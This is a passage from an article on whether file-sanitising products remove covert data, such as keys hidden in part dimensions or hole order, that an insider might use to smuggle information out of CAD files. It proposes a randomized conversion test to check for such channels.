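Tutin quotes a US government office as saying that, in government and commercial tests, this type of product was highly effective against malware, including data theft started by malware. Data theft is closer to the problem of covert payloads, but the statement doesn't cover an insider who hides a key in the dimensions of a bracket.

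A product's success at stopping malware is not evidence that it removes covert data. Malicious code has to reach a program in a form the program will run, so removing a script or changing a few bytes can disable it. A hidden message needs only a difference the recipient can recognise, such as the order in which a file lists two holes. A product could therefore remove all the malware in a test and still leave the order of the rows and the last digit of every number unchanged.

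A lack of alerts isn't evidence either. Everfox says its extraction and rebuilding software deliberately doesn't try to detect malicious content or smuggled data, although it logs files it can't process as expected.

A more useful test would apply the output count suggested for netlists to one of the company's own parts. The tester converts 1,000 versions of the part's file, with every known free choice set at random. The tester then varies the dimensions within their tolerances, compares the number of outputs with the number expected from the rounding step, and checks that every converted part still meets its drawing. A thousand random versions will almost certainly expose an ordinary two-way choice that survives conversion, but they can miss a fault that appears only in parts with more than 255 holes.
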